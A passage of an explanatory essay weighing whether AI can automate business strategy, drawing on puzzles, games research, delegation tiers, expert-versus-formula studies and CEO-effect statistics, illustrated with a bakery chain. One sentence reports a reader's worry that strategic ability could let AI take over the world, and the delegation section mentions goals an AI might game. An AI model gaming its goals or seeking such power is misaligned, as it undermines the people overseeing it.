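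Felin and Holweg themselves pointed to ARC, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to test whether AI can solve problems it hasn't met, where memorised answers would be no help. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that this model scored 97.5% on the first version. In the third version, players have to discover the rules and aims of unfamiliar games by trying things. People can solve all of the games, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). So models can solve many new problems but still have more trouble than people when they must find out what the problem is.

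Felin could accept all this and defend a narrower claim. Finding a proof doesn't require learning anything new about the world, because a proof follows from axioms, but developing a theory about customers in another country does. People have also already stated famous open problems precisely, so solving one doesn't show that a model can formulate the right problem. Felin and Holweg regard formulating the right problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one.

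The part of the narrower claim about learning new things about the world depends on scarce feedback, specifically the lack of a verifier. Lean can pick out the one correct proof among a thousand attempts, so a model can be wrong 999 times and still succeed. If a model gave the bakery's owners a thousand plans and only one was good, they would have no comparable way to tell which one it was.

Felin's point about formulating problems is harder to explain in terms of feedback than the rest of the case, and there is little direct evidence on it. The closest evidence comes from METR's task of designing new tests of AI. Models are still weak at this task, though they seem to be improving.

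### Would the argument rule out new software?

Felin's premises would also imply that models can't write new software, because they learn from existing code, which doesn't include programs that nobody has written. But models write new programs every day, including simple ones like the bakery's tool for comparing opening hours.

Felin could say that such a tool only recombines familiar parts, whereas the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, in 1979, was a new idea. That distinction is reasonable, but it separates routine from original work in every field. A model trained on the medical texts of 1980 would have had no name for AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981, but it could still have diagnosed most patients. Similarly, opening station shops in another country mostly means adapting what other retailers have tried.

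The argument therefore supports the difficulty view only if strategy needs originality much more often than coding does. Felin has reason to think it does, since new value arises where a firm sees something that others don't. A program for comparing opening hours is just as useful if a thousand other companies have one like it. But if the bakery and its rivals all ask the same model where to open and get the same answer, they will compete for the same customers and leases.

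## The argument from private knowledge, rivals and accountability

A model could reason about new situations as well as any person and still give the bakery's owners bad advice. It might have no information about the head baker's plan to retire or the distrust between two of the owners. A rival might be using the same model. And the owners might refuse to let it decide anything, however good its record. People who doubt that AI will do strategy often raise these three problems together, but each is a separate argument with a different answer.

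### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Aaron Chatterji, a strategy scholar at Duke University who was also OpenAI's chief economist at the time, argues in his essay in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that strategy is an integrating function that has to fit with finance, marketing, sales and operations. AI can already write a market research report, but a human strategist also checks the report, adapts it to the company and persuades the chief executive to act on it. This takes an unusual amount of context about competitors, institutions and the company's own abilities, and Chatterji says the most common AI tools have access to little of it.

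At the bakery, the finance director may know the bank won't lend more than €2 million. The kitchen manager knows the ovens are already full at five in the morning. A shop manager near the border has noticed foreign customers coming in on Saturdays. All three facts affect the decision about the neighbouring country, and perhaps only the bank's limit is written down. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, thinks people are still better than AI at picking up such cues, which often depend on being in the room.

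Jessica Hullman adds that models are good at finding one relevant detail in a long document but poor at noticing that something is missing. A model that has the accounts but not the bank's limit may therefore write a confident plan instead of asking about loans. She also says models can help people find gaps in a vague description of a problem, so the weakness depends partly on what someone asks them to do.

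Programmers and doctors rely on unwritten context too. METR's contractors were much slower than the maintainers of the same code, who knew things that weren't in the instructions. AI has still made progress in software, partly because programmers keep code, its history and discussions of bugs where a program can read them. A bakery chain could do something similar by recording meetings, giving an AI system access to its accounts and letting it question staff. The system could interview all sixty shop managers in an afternoon, which no chief executive could do.

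Better access won't uncover everything. A manager who fears that her shop will close has a reason to hide its problems from a human strategist as well as from an AI system. But she might confide in a colleague she has known for years and say nothing to a system that keeps a transcript. The colleague's advantage would come from trust rather than better reasoning, and a chief executive hired from another company would start without it.

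### Goals that nobody has settled

Some of what a strategist needs to know isn't known to anyone at the start. Hullman describes strategy as a process in which a firm works out its goals while it asks questions and gathers information. The bakery's owners may realise how much they care about keeping control only when they see a plan that needs an outside investor. She concludes that people have to stay involved, because otherwise there is no reason to expect an AI system's plans to match the firm's goals and values.

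She is right that access to records wouldn't reveal a goal that doesn't exist yet. But consultants have the same problem. They present some options, watch their clients' reactions and revise the plan, and an AI system could do this too. The owners would still have to say what they want. Under a strict definition of automation, AI therefore hasn't automated the whole decision, but under that definition it also hasn't automated all of programming as long as a customer has to say what the program is for.

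Mari Sako, a management scholar at the University of Oxford, borrows a division of professional work into diagnosis (classifying a problem), inference (reasoning about it) and treatment (acting on it). In a merger, strategists examine the other company's finances, apply what they know about finance, and then recommend how to pay for the deal. Sako thinks machines may take over much of the diagnosis and inference. She expects treatment to be the hardest to automate because it requires judgment about a specific situation and draws on know-how that experts can't fully put into words. Someone also has to frame the problem before diagnosis begins. Exams test accuracy on problems that someone else has framed, so she doesn't consider a model's high exam marks good evidence of professional judgment.

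This division doesn't separate strategy from medicine, since Sako also applies it to doctors, auditors and lawyers. If treatment is the hardest part, AI should lag at treatment in every profession. Treatment also isn't always harder than diagnosis. A coding agent that finds a fault in a program can often fix it, because tests quickly show whether the fix works and a programmer can undo it if it doesn't.

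Sako's own explanation is close to the argument from scarce feedback. Like the economist Daron Acemoglu, she calls a task hard to learn when there is no simple, measurable link between actions and results and what works depends heavily on context. She allows that technology may one day make such tasks easy to learn. People would then have to decide whether they want AI to do strategy, which she treats as a separate question from whether it can.

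### Why disagreement is useful

Evans is less worried about missing facts than about AI systems that give a single polished answer. He argues that good management teams keep disagreeing about substance, which makes them more sensitive to weak signs of trouble or opportunity. In experiments he describes, people who received one credible AI recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. They did much better, but felt less confident, when the AI openly argued for or against their initial view. When two AI systems argued opposite sides in front of them, people judged more accurately and had a better sense of how far to trust their own judgment.

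These experiments are a good reason to change how AI presents advice, but they don't show that AI can't do strategy. Evans himself reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers develop something like an argument between different perspectives in their written reasoning. Nobody programmed them to do this, and he reports that they do it more on harder problems.

Still, arguing can't supply missing knowledge. The kitchen manager may object to a plan because she knows the ovens are full. Five copies of a model that all read the same files could argue for hours without finding this out. Disagreement in a company is valuable partly because different people know different things, so an AI system needs access to those people as well as a process for criticising its own plans.

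### When rivals have the same tools

Even a system with all the relevant facts might not give the bakery an advantage. Jay Barney of the University of Utah and Martin Reeves, chair of the BCG Henderson Institute, made this argument in a 2024 article. Steam engines, electric motors and personal computers transformed business, but such technologies rarely gave companies a lasting advantage, because practically every company had to adopt them. Barney and Reeves expect AI to remove advantages more often than it creates them. They make an exception for a company that already has something its rivals can't copy with AI, since AI may help the company get more value from it.

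In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, for example, Barney says that if several people ask a chatbot for seven promising toothbrush innovations, they all get about the same list.

The table shows why identical advice can lose its value. Suppose the bakery and one rival are about to enter the neighbouring country, and each has enough money to open either in railway stations or in the suburbs. The numbers are invented yearly profits in millions of euros, with the bakery's profit first.

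| | Rival opens in stations | Rival opens in suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery opens in stations** | 4, 4 | 10, 6 |
| **Bakery opens in suburbs** | 6, 10 | 2, 2 |

Say the rival would normally choose the suburbs. If only the bakery has an AI system, and the system recommends stations, the bakery earns €10 million and the rival €6 million. If the rival then buys the same system and gets the same recommendation, both earn €4 million, so the recommendation is worth €6 million less to the bakery.

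A better system would take the rival into account. It could look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies such that no player can gain by changing only their own. One such equilibrium has each chain choosing at random, with a probability *p* of opening in stations that makes both locations equally profitable on average:

4p + 10(1 − p) = 6p + 2(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.8, and each chain can expect €5.2 million. That is better than €4 million, but neither chain has an advantage over the other. The same would be true if each hired an equally good human strategist. Barney and Reeves's argument is therefore about who profits from AI and doesn't imply that AI is bad at strategy. A company that went without a good system could even fall behind.

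Csaszar replies that the internet was also becoming available to everyone in 1995, yet Amazon and Google built lasting advantages by understanding better than others what it made possible. Lakhani likewise expects advantage to go to the firms that learn fastest how to use AI. Companies can also give a model private information, such as the kitchen manager's knowledge of the ovens, so its advice would differ between companies. When such knowledge is unwritten, it is harder for AI to advise the company, but also harder for rivals to get the same advice.

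Common tools may nevertheless push people in the same direction. Evans reports that scientists who adopt AI tools get 160% more citations but move towards established subjects with plenty of data, so the range of questions they study shrinks. Scientists who adopt AI may already have been more ambitious, which would explain some of the extra citations. If the narrowing is real, though, each scientist can benefit from AI while science as a whole explores less, and companies could face the same problem.

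### Poker and Diplomacy

Rivals also make decisions harder by hiding what they know and reacting to what others do. Games have both features, and AI has a long record of playing them. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) associates chess with reasoning, the hidden-role game Werewolf with social deduction, and poker with managing risk.

In the two-player form of poker that researchers study most, no-limit Texas Hold'em, neither player sees the other's cards and the tree of possible games has more than 10¹⁶⁴ positions. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the program Libratus reached superhuman play after more than 15 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour).

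Such programs use a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. In its basic form, the program plays against itself and works out, for each decision, how much more it would have won with each of the other actions. It adds up these "regrets" over many rounds and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If calling a bet would have won 3 chips more in total and raising would have won 1 more, the program next calls 75% of the time and raises 25% of the time. Its average play gradually approaches a Nash equilibrium. The method works because the rules of poker let the program calculate what the other actions would have won, which the bakery's owners can't do.

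Language models play much worse without help. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), Li and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against a very strong poker program, and used a score that removes much of the luck of the cards. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, and GPT-5.5 lost 132. In one hand, Opus 4.6 held a four with two more on the table, but described its cards as a worthless king and queen. Models can explain the principles of poker fluently, so Li and colleagues suspect that models often fail to pick the principle that matters for a given hand.

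To test this, they wrote guidance for about 60 betting situations, based on what expert players know. A simple program read the state of the game, gave the model only the relevant advice and ruled out unreasonable actions. This reduced losses to 57 for GPT-5.5 and 80 for Opus 4.6. Slumbot, a strong older program, had lost 194 against the same opponent, and GPT-5.5 did better even without guidance. However, the experts had done part of the work in advance, and the models still lost to the best program. A company's rivals are easier opponents in one respect, because they don't play anything like an equilibrium. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that older models such as GPT-4o lost to an equilibrium-based program in simpler kinds of poker, but that large models could take advantage of opponents who played less perfectly.

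Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and break alliances, adds negotiation. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), people long considered the game beyond the reach of AI because it depends as much on social coordination as on tactics. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which negotiates in ordinary language. Li and colleagues credit it with human-level play. Meta also introduced Diplodocus for a version of the game in which players can't talk.

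Diplodocus repeatedly used strategies that experienced players would avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with its navy. An expert named Zijlstra recalled a game in which it moved into his home territory early, which players often treat as an act of war, and still finished in an extremely strong position. He later used some of its ideas himself. This is evidence that AI can do more than repeat familiar strategies, although Diplodocus learned largely by playing the game rather than reading about it.

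Meta designed these systems for a single game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets general language models play the full game without special training. The larger models did best, but even the smaller ones played adequately.

#### Do models read their opponents better than people do?

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to compare people and language models directly. A player who chooses at random can't lose on average, but winning consistently requires spotting a pattern in the opponent's moves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared records of 411 people with language models under closely matched conditions. Each game had 300 rounds, and the opponents were 15 simple programs, each with a pattern that players could learn to exploit.

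Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the computer opponents that followed fixed rules. People eventually reached a similar win rate, but the models found the patterns much sooner. Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that predicted each player's choices. The program that best fitted people's choices tracked how often the opponent had played each move, while the programs for the stronger models also tracked which moves tended to follow which. These programs are only possible explanations of how the players decided. The human players were not experts, and the researchers all worked at Google, which makes Gemini.

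Older models had done worse. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, against two programs that reacted to wins and losses in fixed ways. Against one program, the models averaged 4.5 more wins than losses, while people averaged 2.0 more. Against the other, people averaged 6.4 more wins than losses, while the models averaged 6.4 more losses than wins. The two studies used different opponents, so their results don't show exactly how much models improved, but the later results suggest that poor adaptation was partly a weakness of particular models.

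Neither study included an opponent as flexible as a good human competitor. Some of Wang and colleagues' opponent programs did look for patterns in the player's moves, and both people and models generally won less against those. None of the programs that best described how the players behaved accounted for an opponent trying to predict the players' moves. A rival bakery will try to guess the owners' plans, and nothing in this experiment suggests that people handle that better than models do.

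#### What games leave out

In all these games, somebody has already listed the players and the possible moves. In the neighbouring country, a supermarket that neither bakery had thought of might start selling fresh bread, or the city might close a station for two years. The local rival could be a family firm whose owners would rather lose money than close their grandfather's shop, in which case its profits would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Finding out what numbers to put in the payoff table would be the hardest part of using it.

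Poker programs also practise against themselves millions of times under the exact rules of the game, whereas the bakery can't rehearse its entry. Their success shows that hidden information, bluffing and rivalry are not enough to put a task beyond AI. It is much weaker evidence of how well AI would do when the players don't yet know what game they are playing.

### Who answers for the decision

Even if an AI system handled all of this and its plans regularly turned out better than those of the bakery's managers, the owners might not let it sign a lease. Chatterji distinguishes between what AI can do and what people will let it do, and expects that a person will have to be accountable for whether a strategy succeeds.

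The delegation ladder, from the introduction to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, ranks how much control people give AI. It is based on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, but that scale mixes how much control a car has with what it can do, while the ladder covers only control.

| Tier | What the AI system does | Example at the bakery | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational support, like an analyst | Gathers and summarises information | Reports on rivals' prices | People make all the decisions |
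| 2. Tactical recommender, like an associate | Suggests options for a problem that people have framed | Lists ways to enter the neighbouring country | People choose and remain responsible |
| 3. Bounded operator, like a unit manager | Makes repeated decisions within fixed limits | Adjusts prices daily by up to 5% | Formal rules cover audits and when to call in a person |
| 4. Strategic executive, like a chief executive | Proposes or carries out major commitments | Signs leases and moves money abroad | The board has to settle authority and liability beforehand |

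According to the introduction, how far up the ladder a company will go depends on four conditions. People must be able to score the system's decisions credibly and repeatedly, limit or reverse its losses, state the goal in a way that doesn't encourage the system to game it, and audit the system and assign responsibility for what it does.

The introduction uses algorithmic trading as an analogy. A trading program makes many decisions, and profits and losses soon show how good they were. The firm can cap the amount at risk, its goal is fairly clear, and it answers for the trades. Once programs had a verified record of better performance, competition quickly pushed firms to hand decisions to them. But according to the introduction, strategy has slower feedback, less certain causes and vaguer goals. The bakery's daily pricing meets the four conditions fairly well. Its entry into another country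 clearly fails the conditions on scoring and limited losses, and its owners still disagree about the goal.

The conditions don't depend on how much reasoning a task takes. A company might let a program set thousands of prices in ways no manager could follow, because the results are easy to measure. The introduction therefore predicts that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure. It also says that explanations are sometimes optional when performance is good, but that companies often demand them for audits and legitimacy.

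#### Slow adoption is weak evidence of inability

If companies would refuse to delegate major decisions whether or not AI was good at them, their refusal is weak evidence that AI is bad at them. Suppose 95% of boards would refuse to let a poor system choose new markets, and 90% would refuse a good one. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the system is poor by only 95/90, or about 1.06, which would raise a 50% chance to about 51%. Many boards refusing for the same reason wouldn't add much evidence, because their refusals aren't independent.

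Medicine has the same problem. Patients harmed by negligent care can generally sue the doctor or the hospital, so a hospital that let software read X-rays alone would have to settle who pays for a missed tumour. The Swedish screening trial and the Nairobi study both kept a person involved in every case, but the software might still have been able to read some of the images or diagnose some of the patients on its own. Researchers can only find out by comparing its answers with the truth.

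Trust also depends on more than accuracy. Lakhani cites a German study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of the problems they were looking for and had a false-positive rate of about 31%. Patients still go to dentists, who can explain what they are doing and answer for their mistakes.

Liability is not an obvious reason to expect strategy to take longer to automate than medicine. American courts generally don't hold directors liable for an honest and informed business decision that turns out badly. Directors who approved an AI system's plan without understanding it might lose some of that protection, which would encourage them to keep a person involved. Sako doubts that many people would find it morally repugnant to let AI do most strategy work, and contrasts this with occupations in which a human touch is central.

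Refusing to delegate can still slow a system's improvement. A system that never makes decisions has no track record, and without one the owners have no reason to let it decide anything. The bakery could delegate gradually, letting the system set prices in five shops before it chooses the location of a new one. Success at setting prices wouldn't prove that the system could choose a country, because the tasks are different, but it would give the owners more evidence than a well-written plan.

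### Which arguments support a difference in kind?

The argument from accountability supports only the prediction that automation will be delayed. The delay could be permanent if people decide that a human must always answer for certain decisions, but this would be a choice about who holds authority and wouldn't make AI any worse at judging which market to enter.

The argument about common tools doesn't support the difficulty view either, because it is about how the gains from good advice are shared. The existence of rivals would support the view only if people were better than AI at anticipating opponents who change the game itself. The evidence from poker, Diplomacy and rock-paper-scissors gives no reason to think they are, but it doesn't rule this out, because the rules of those games are fixed.

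Most private knowledge also delays automation, but better records, wider permissions and more trust would shorten the delay. Unsettled goals come closest to making strategy different in kind, because nobody can give an AI system information that doesn't exist. But the owners' right to choose their goals doesn't make them good at finding a strategy to achieve those goals.

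## The argument that human strategists set a low bar

The bakery's owners don't need a perfect strategist, only a better one than the people they would otherwise rely on. The parity view's positive case is that this is a modest standard:

1. People judge whether AI has automated a task by comparing it with the people who do the task now.
2. People do poorly at strategic judgment.
3. So an AI system needs only modest skill to match them.
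4. Methods that already work in other fields can supply that much skill.
5. So strategic judgment is no harder to automate than coding, diagnosis or teaching.

Most of the research is about how well people do. The claim about methods needs separate evidence, because machines might do just as badly at a task that people do badly.

### Gooen's case

The fullest version of the argument is Gooen's *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (2025). An "AI intellectual" is software that does high-level strategic analysis about as well as the executives, policy analysts and investment strategists who do it now. For example, it could identify which public companies would gain most from firing their chief executives. Gooen calls the post a collection of thoughts and leaves the hard data for later, so he mostly offers arguments rather than findings.

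He starts with the writers and forecasters his readers trust most. They rely mainly on public information and careful analysis, which he thinks software could imitate. This argument is more convincing for a think tank writing about trade policy than for the bakery, where only the kitchen manager knows some of the most important facts.

He argues that executives are less impressive strategists than people assume. He estimates that most spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, and says they seem to owe their positions to a long list of skills rather than to great strategic insight. A decathlon champion is likewise rarely the world's best javelin thrower. His point about how executives are selected is reasonable, but time spent on strategy is weak evidence of skill, since a surgeon who operates one day a week may still be excellent.

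One objection is that AI improves only where a verifier can score it. Gooen replies that models are also getting better at parts of coding that are hard to score, such as elegance, documentation and maintainability. He suggests testing strategic ability by having systems play strategy games such as Civilization 5, forecast events, or predict what particular experts would conclude after long deliberation. The last test fits poorly with his low opinion of human strategists, because a system that predicted experts perfectly would copy their mistakes.

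Gooen also doubts that people have some "secret sauce", such as an ability to handle deep uncertainty or to come up with questions as well as answers. He hasn't seen rigorous arguments for most of these claims, and would bet against any of these abilities proving to be a real limit on automation. Felin has since argued at length for a similar human advantage. Felin's broad claim that models only restate old patterns is hard to defend, but Gooen's post contains no answer to the narrower claim about finding the right question.

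Gooen accepts that people are arguably still better at work that is hard to verify. He expects the first complete systems to be mediocre and possibly slow, but he wouldn't mind paying perhaps $10 an hour to talk to one. His confidence in these systems comes partly from building such tools himself and finding that simple prompting and ordinary software made language models' results much better.

#### Objections from readers

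A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that AI might one day answer strategic questions better than people, but asked how anyone could test this, and why people would trust a system without a test. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult, but replied that people should be equally suspicious of most human strategists. He expects that when tests appear, the best AI systems will get mediocre results and most prominent people will refuse to take part.

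He also expects good systems to rarely contradict themselves, almost never invent facts, disclose conflicts of interest, and forecast in many fields about as well as Metaculus forecasters who spend ten hours on each question. Few pundits could show that they meet these standards, but only the forecasting standard compares a system's judgment with what later happens.

Another reader, on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that people can rerun an AI system with different inputs. The bakery could submit the same decision a hundred times with the options in a different order, and see whether the recommendation changed when it shouldn't. This is an advantage over testing a human strategist, who would remember the earlier rounds. A system that fails this test is unreliable, but a system that passes could still give the same wrong answer every time.

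Gooen also proposed a slower test. An AI system or a person recommends a strategy today, and forecasting systems now predict the score that the most trusted AI evaluator will give it in ten years. The owners would have the predicted score within minutes. But the future evaluator would still have to work out how the rejected options would have turned out, and ten more years of computing progress might not make that possible.

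One LessWrong reader worried that strategic ability could be the last ability AI needs to become powerful enough to take over the world, and preferred more passive systems. This is an objection to building AI strategists, not to the claim that someone could build them.

### Does strategy belong with chess or with vision?

Gooen sees no clear reason why strategy should be harder than the work AI already does. People have been wrong before about which tasks are hard for machines. The computer scientist Donald Knuth was struck that AI had managed nearly everything that requires "thinking" but little of what people and animals do without thinking. The roboticist Hans Moravec similarly wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could play draughts at an adult's level but couldn't see or move about as well as a one-year-old.

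Moravec explained his paradox by arguing that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but far less time to refine abstract reasoning. On this account, abstract reasoning feels difficult because people are bad at it, not because it needs much computation. If strategy is mostly abstract reasoning, the paradox supports the parity view. But a strategist also has to notice when a supplier is bluffing or a partner has lost interest, and evolution may have had much longer to refine those abilities.

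Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, told an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that few people had tried to automate theorising about the world, making grand schemes, winning political struggles or starting companies, presumably because these also require skills such as visual perception and common sense. She asked whether, once AI had those skills, the rest would be as easy to automate as chess or as hard as visual perception had been. Another participant, Sebastian Hagen, replied that nobody had automated maths or programming either, although they resemble research and don't require complicated interaction with the world.

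Since then, models have learned to handle images and everyday language, and rapid progress in maths and programming has followed. This is some evidence that the remaining thinking tasks come fairly easily once the basic skills are in place. But maths and programming also have unusually good verifiers, so the argument from scarce feedback implies the same order. Political struggles and new companies would be a better test, because they require thinking but have poor verifiers.

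### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have produced the best evidence that human judgment is poor. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between trained professionals and simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as how well students would do or whether prisoners would reoffend. The professionals clearly outperformed the formulas in at most one comparison.

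Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In the review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues' 2006 meta-analysis of mental health predictions estimated that statistical methods were 13% more accurate than professionals in the most rigorous studies.

Philip Tetlock's research is closer to strategy. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates over about two decades from 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. Many questions had three answers, such as whether a country's growth would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every answer the same probability. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than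 the experts. Gooen relies on this research when he says that most claims by intellectuals are suspect.

One problem with the low-bar argument is that a machine could match the average political expert without being any good at forecasting. Assigning equal probabilities to the possible outcomes takes no skill, and it came close to matching Tetlock's experts. Matching programmers or doctors, by contrast, takes real skill because they do their jobs well. Another problem is that Tetlock's experts may have done badly because the events were close to unpredictable, in which case AI would have little room to do better.

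#### Can a formula allow for a broken leg?

Felin draws a different lesson from Meehl's 1954 book. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* he cites it for the point that a pattern across many cases may explain little about a single case, and strategy is about single cases. Meehl took that problem seriously. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

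The bakery's managers might think they have a broken-leg case, such as a rumour that the main railway station abroad will close. They will sometimes be right, but managers who treat every rumour as a reason to ignore the usual odds will do worse than the formula over many decisions, even though each decision is a single case.

A language model has an advantage over the formulas of 1954 because it can read about the broken leg in ordinary words, even if nobody designed it to expect one. But it may lack the formulas' consistency, since it may give different answers to the same question or change its answer when someone rewords the question. The evidence that formulas beat experts therefore doesn't show that language models would too, so they need to be tested separately.

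The formulas also relied on people to choose their inputs. The psychologist Robyn Dawes found in the 1970s that a formula could often beat experts even if it gave every input equal weight, as long as it had the right inputs and combined them consistently. Machines were better at combining the inputs, but a person had to know that, say, a prisoner's age and past offences were worth including.

### How much a chief executive matters

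Management researchers have tried to measure how much of a company's success is due to its chief executive. They usually start with yearly return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what the company owns. They remove the effects of the year, the industry and the company, then credit the chief executive with any remaining variation that coincides with their time in office. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, report that most estimates of the chief executive's share are near 15%.

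Some of that credit belongs to luck. If a company's profits were completely random and it had two chief executives for five years each, one would have a higher average profit, and this method would count the gap as a difference in leadership. In 2014 Markus Fitza found a chief-executive effect of 17.7% in real data, then replaced every company's returns with random numbers and still found an average effect of 13.3%.

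A short calculation explains how random numbers produce such a large effect. In pure noise, every extra variable accounts for about the same small share of the variation by accident. The expected effect is therefore

(chief executives − companies) / (company-years − 1)

Quigley and Graffin repeated the test with 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 companies and 20,348 company-years. The formula gives 2,228 / 20,347, or 11.0%, which is the figure they got.

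Fitza subtracted the upper end of his range for random data from the real effect, and concluded that only about 4 or 5% of the variation could clearly be credited to chief executives. Quigley and Graffin objected that he had exaggerated the role of chance, because real returns are not all noise and so fitting the noise in them inflates the effect less than it does in random data. They corrected for the number of variables and used a multilevel model, which accounts for chief executives being grouped within companies, and companies within industries.

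| Analysis | Effect in real data | Effect in random data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original method (2014) | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, similar method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, corrected for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The multilevel model is a weaker answer to Fitza than it looks, because the test it passed used random numbers that were independent from year to year, while luck in business often lasts. A new motorway exit can bring customers to a shop for a decade, whoever is in charge. Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whatever the method.

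#### Shuffling the leaders

In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) found a way to allow for luck that persists over time. They measured how closely changes in results matched leaders' terms of office, then shuffled the order in which the leaders served and measured again. Suppose a company earns €5 million, €5 million and €9 million in three years, with one chief executive for the first two years and another for the third. The real terms fit the profits perfectly. Placing the one-year chief executive first would make the fit worse, because the other's term would then cover a €5 million year and the €9 million year.

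If the real terms fit better than the shuffled ones across very many companies, leaders probably make a difference, though a single company can't show this. Lasting luck improves both fits about equally, so it doesn't create a false effect, but it can make raw figures look impressive. With shuffled terms, American mayors still seemed to explain 61% of the variation in employment across cities.

Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance. They also found that sports coaches clearly affected their teams' results, that national leaders affected economic growth, especially in autocracies, and that American state governors affected public finances and crime but not overall prosperity. But the method they used can miss small effects. In simulations, it usually detected leaders who accounted for 15% of the variation in outcomes, but didn't reliably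 detect those who accounted for 5%.

Other researchers have tested whether knowing who runs a company helps predict its results. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* covered 1,245 companies and 1,779 chief executives over 20 years, and found that this information added little to predictions for data not used to train the models. *Contextualized CEO Effect* reports that text about chief executives' backgrounds and their companies raised the share of variation a model could predict by 3.54 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from the information about the companies.

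*CEOs and Firm Performance* (Koren, Orban and colleagues, 2025) used records of all Hungarian firms from 1992 to 2022 to compare real changes of chief executive with fake ones, assigned at random to firms whose leadership hadn't changed. Performance rose by 3% when the new chief executive was better than the previous one and fell by 2% when the new one was worse. But the paper's model treats strategic decisions as the owners' responsibility and operational decisions as the chief executive's, so these figures mainly measure how well chief executives handle operations. The whole literature partly shares this limitation, because if Gooen is right about how executives spend their time, most of what a chief executive contributes isn't strategy.

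#### What these effects say about skill

All these estimates measure how much chief executives differ from one another, not how good they are. The effect would be close to zero whether they were all excellent or all hopeless. Berry and Fowler point out that careful hiring could leave only good leaders in office, and that replacing one with a random person might still do harm. A small effect is therefore poor evidence that human strategists set a low bar.

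Chance also makes it hard to show that AI is better. Gooen suggests that improving an organisation's big-picture strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. In Quigley and Graffin's main sample the average return on assets was about 4.6%, so this would add about 0.023 percentage points. The returns also varied by about 5.7 points for reasons their multilevel model couldn't explain. With the error rates used earlier to tell a skilled strategist from a guesser, a researcher comparing companies with and without AI would need

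n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (5.7 / 0.023)²

or about 760,000 company-years in each group. If AI advice added a full percentage point, about 400 would be enough. Both figures assume that the companies are otherwise alike and their results independent. Unless AI makes a large difference, company profits are unlikely to show whether it has passed the human standard, and sceptics will find it just as hard to show that people are better.

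### Which people should AI have to beat?

Karim Lakhani thinks critics should compare AI with fallible human experts. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* he accepts that AI lacks causal reasoning, but says that executives rarely use formal game theory or pure causal logic either, and instead make a series of judgments with flawed and incomplete information. As an example of expert error, he cites dentists who missed about half of the problems they were looking for.

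Lakhani is right about the comparison, but the dentists' errors are known because researchers could establish the right answers. Nobody has a similar error rate for strategists, though Lakhani's proposal would help to provide one. He wants people, people with AI, and eventually AI agents alone to work on the same strategic problems in tournaments modelled on Robert Axelrod's contests for computer programs playing the prisoner's dilemma.

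The organizers of such a tournament would also have to decide which strategists to invite, because strategists work in different ways. University of Colorado Boulder's *Secret behind successful CEOs* (2026) describes a survey of 262 chief executives, all Harvard Business School alumni, about how they had made and tested recent strategic changes. Some followed formal, rigorous processes, while others relied heavily on instinct. According to *How Do Chief Executive Officers Make Strategy?* (2025), firms with more structured practices grew faster and were more profitable, especially in industries where strategy is more complex. The difference seemed to come from the arrival of a more structured chief executive rather than from something about the firm.

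An earlier version of the study, Yang, Christensen and colleagues' *How Do CEOs Make Strategy?* (2020), traced part of the difference between executives to a change in Harvard's required strategy course. If a course can change how people make strategy decades later, at least some of the skill is teachable. The sample is a narrow group describing its own habits, and the link with profit doesn't come from an experiment. Still, the study suggests that some executives are considerably better than others, so AI could beat the average one and lose to the best. Tetlock similarly found that experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own theories forecast better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

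Supporters of the parity view have two good replies. First, software can follow a structured process every time without skipping steps. Second, the best strategists are a relevant baseline only for companies that can find and hire them. It can take decades of decisions to tell a skilled strategist from a lucky one, so the bakery's realistic alternative to AI may be someone close to average.

### A better forecast and the wrong goal

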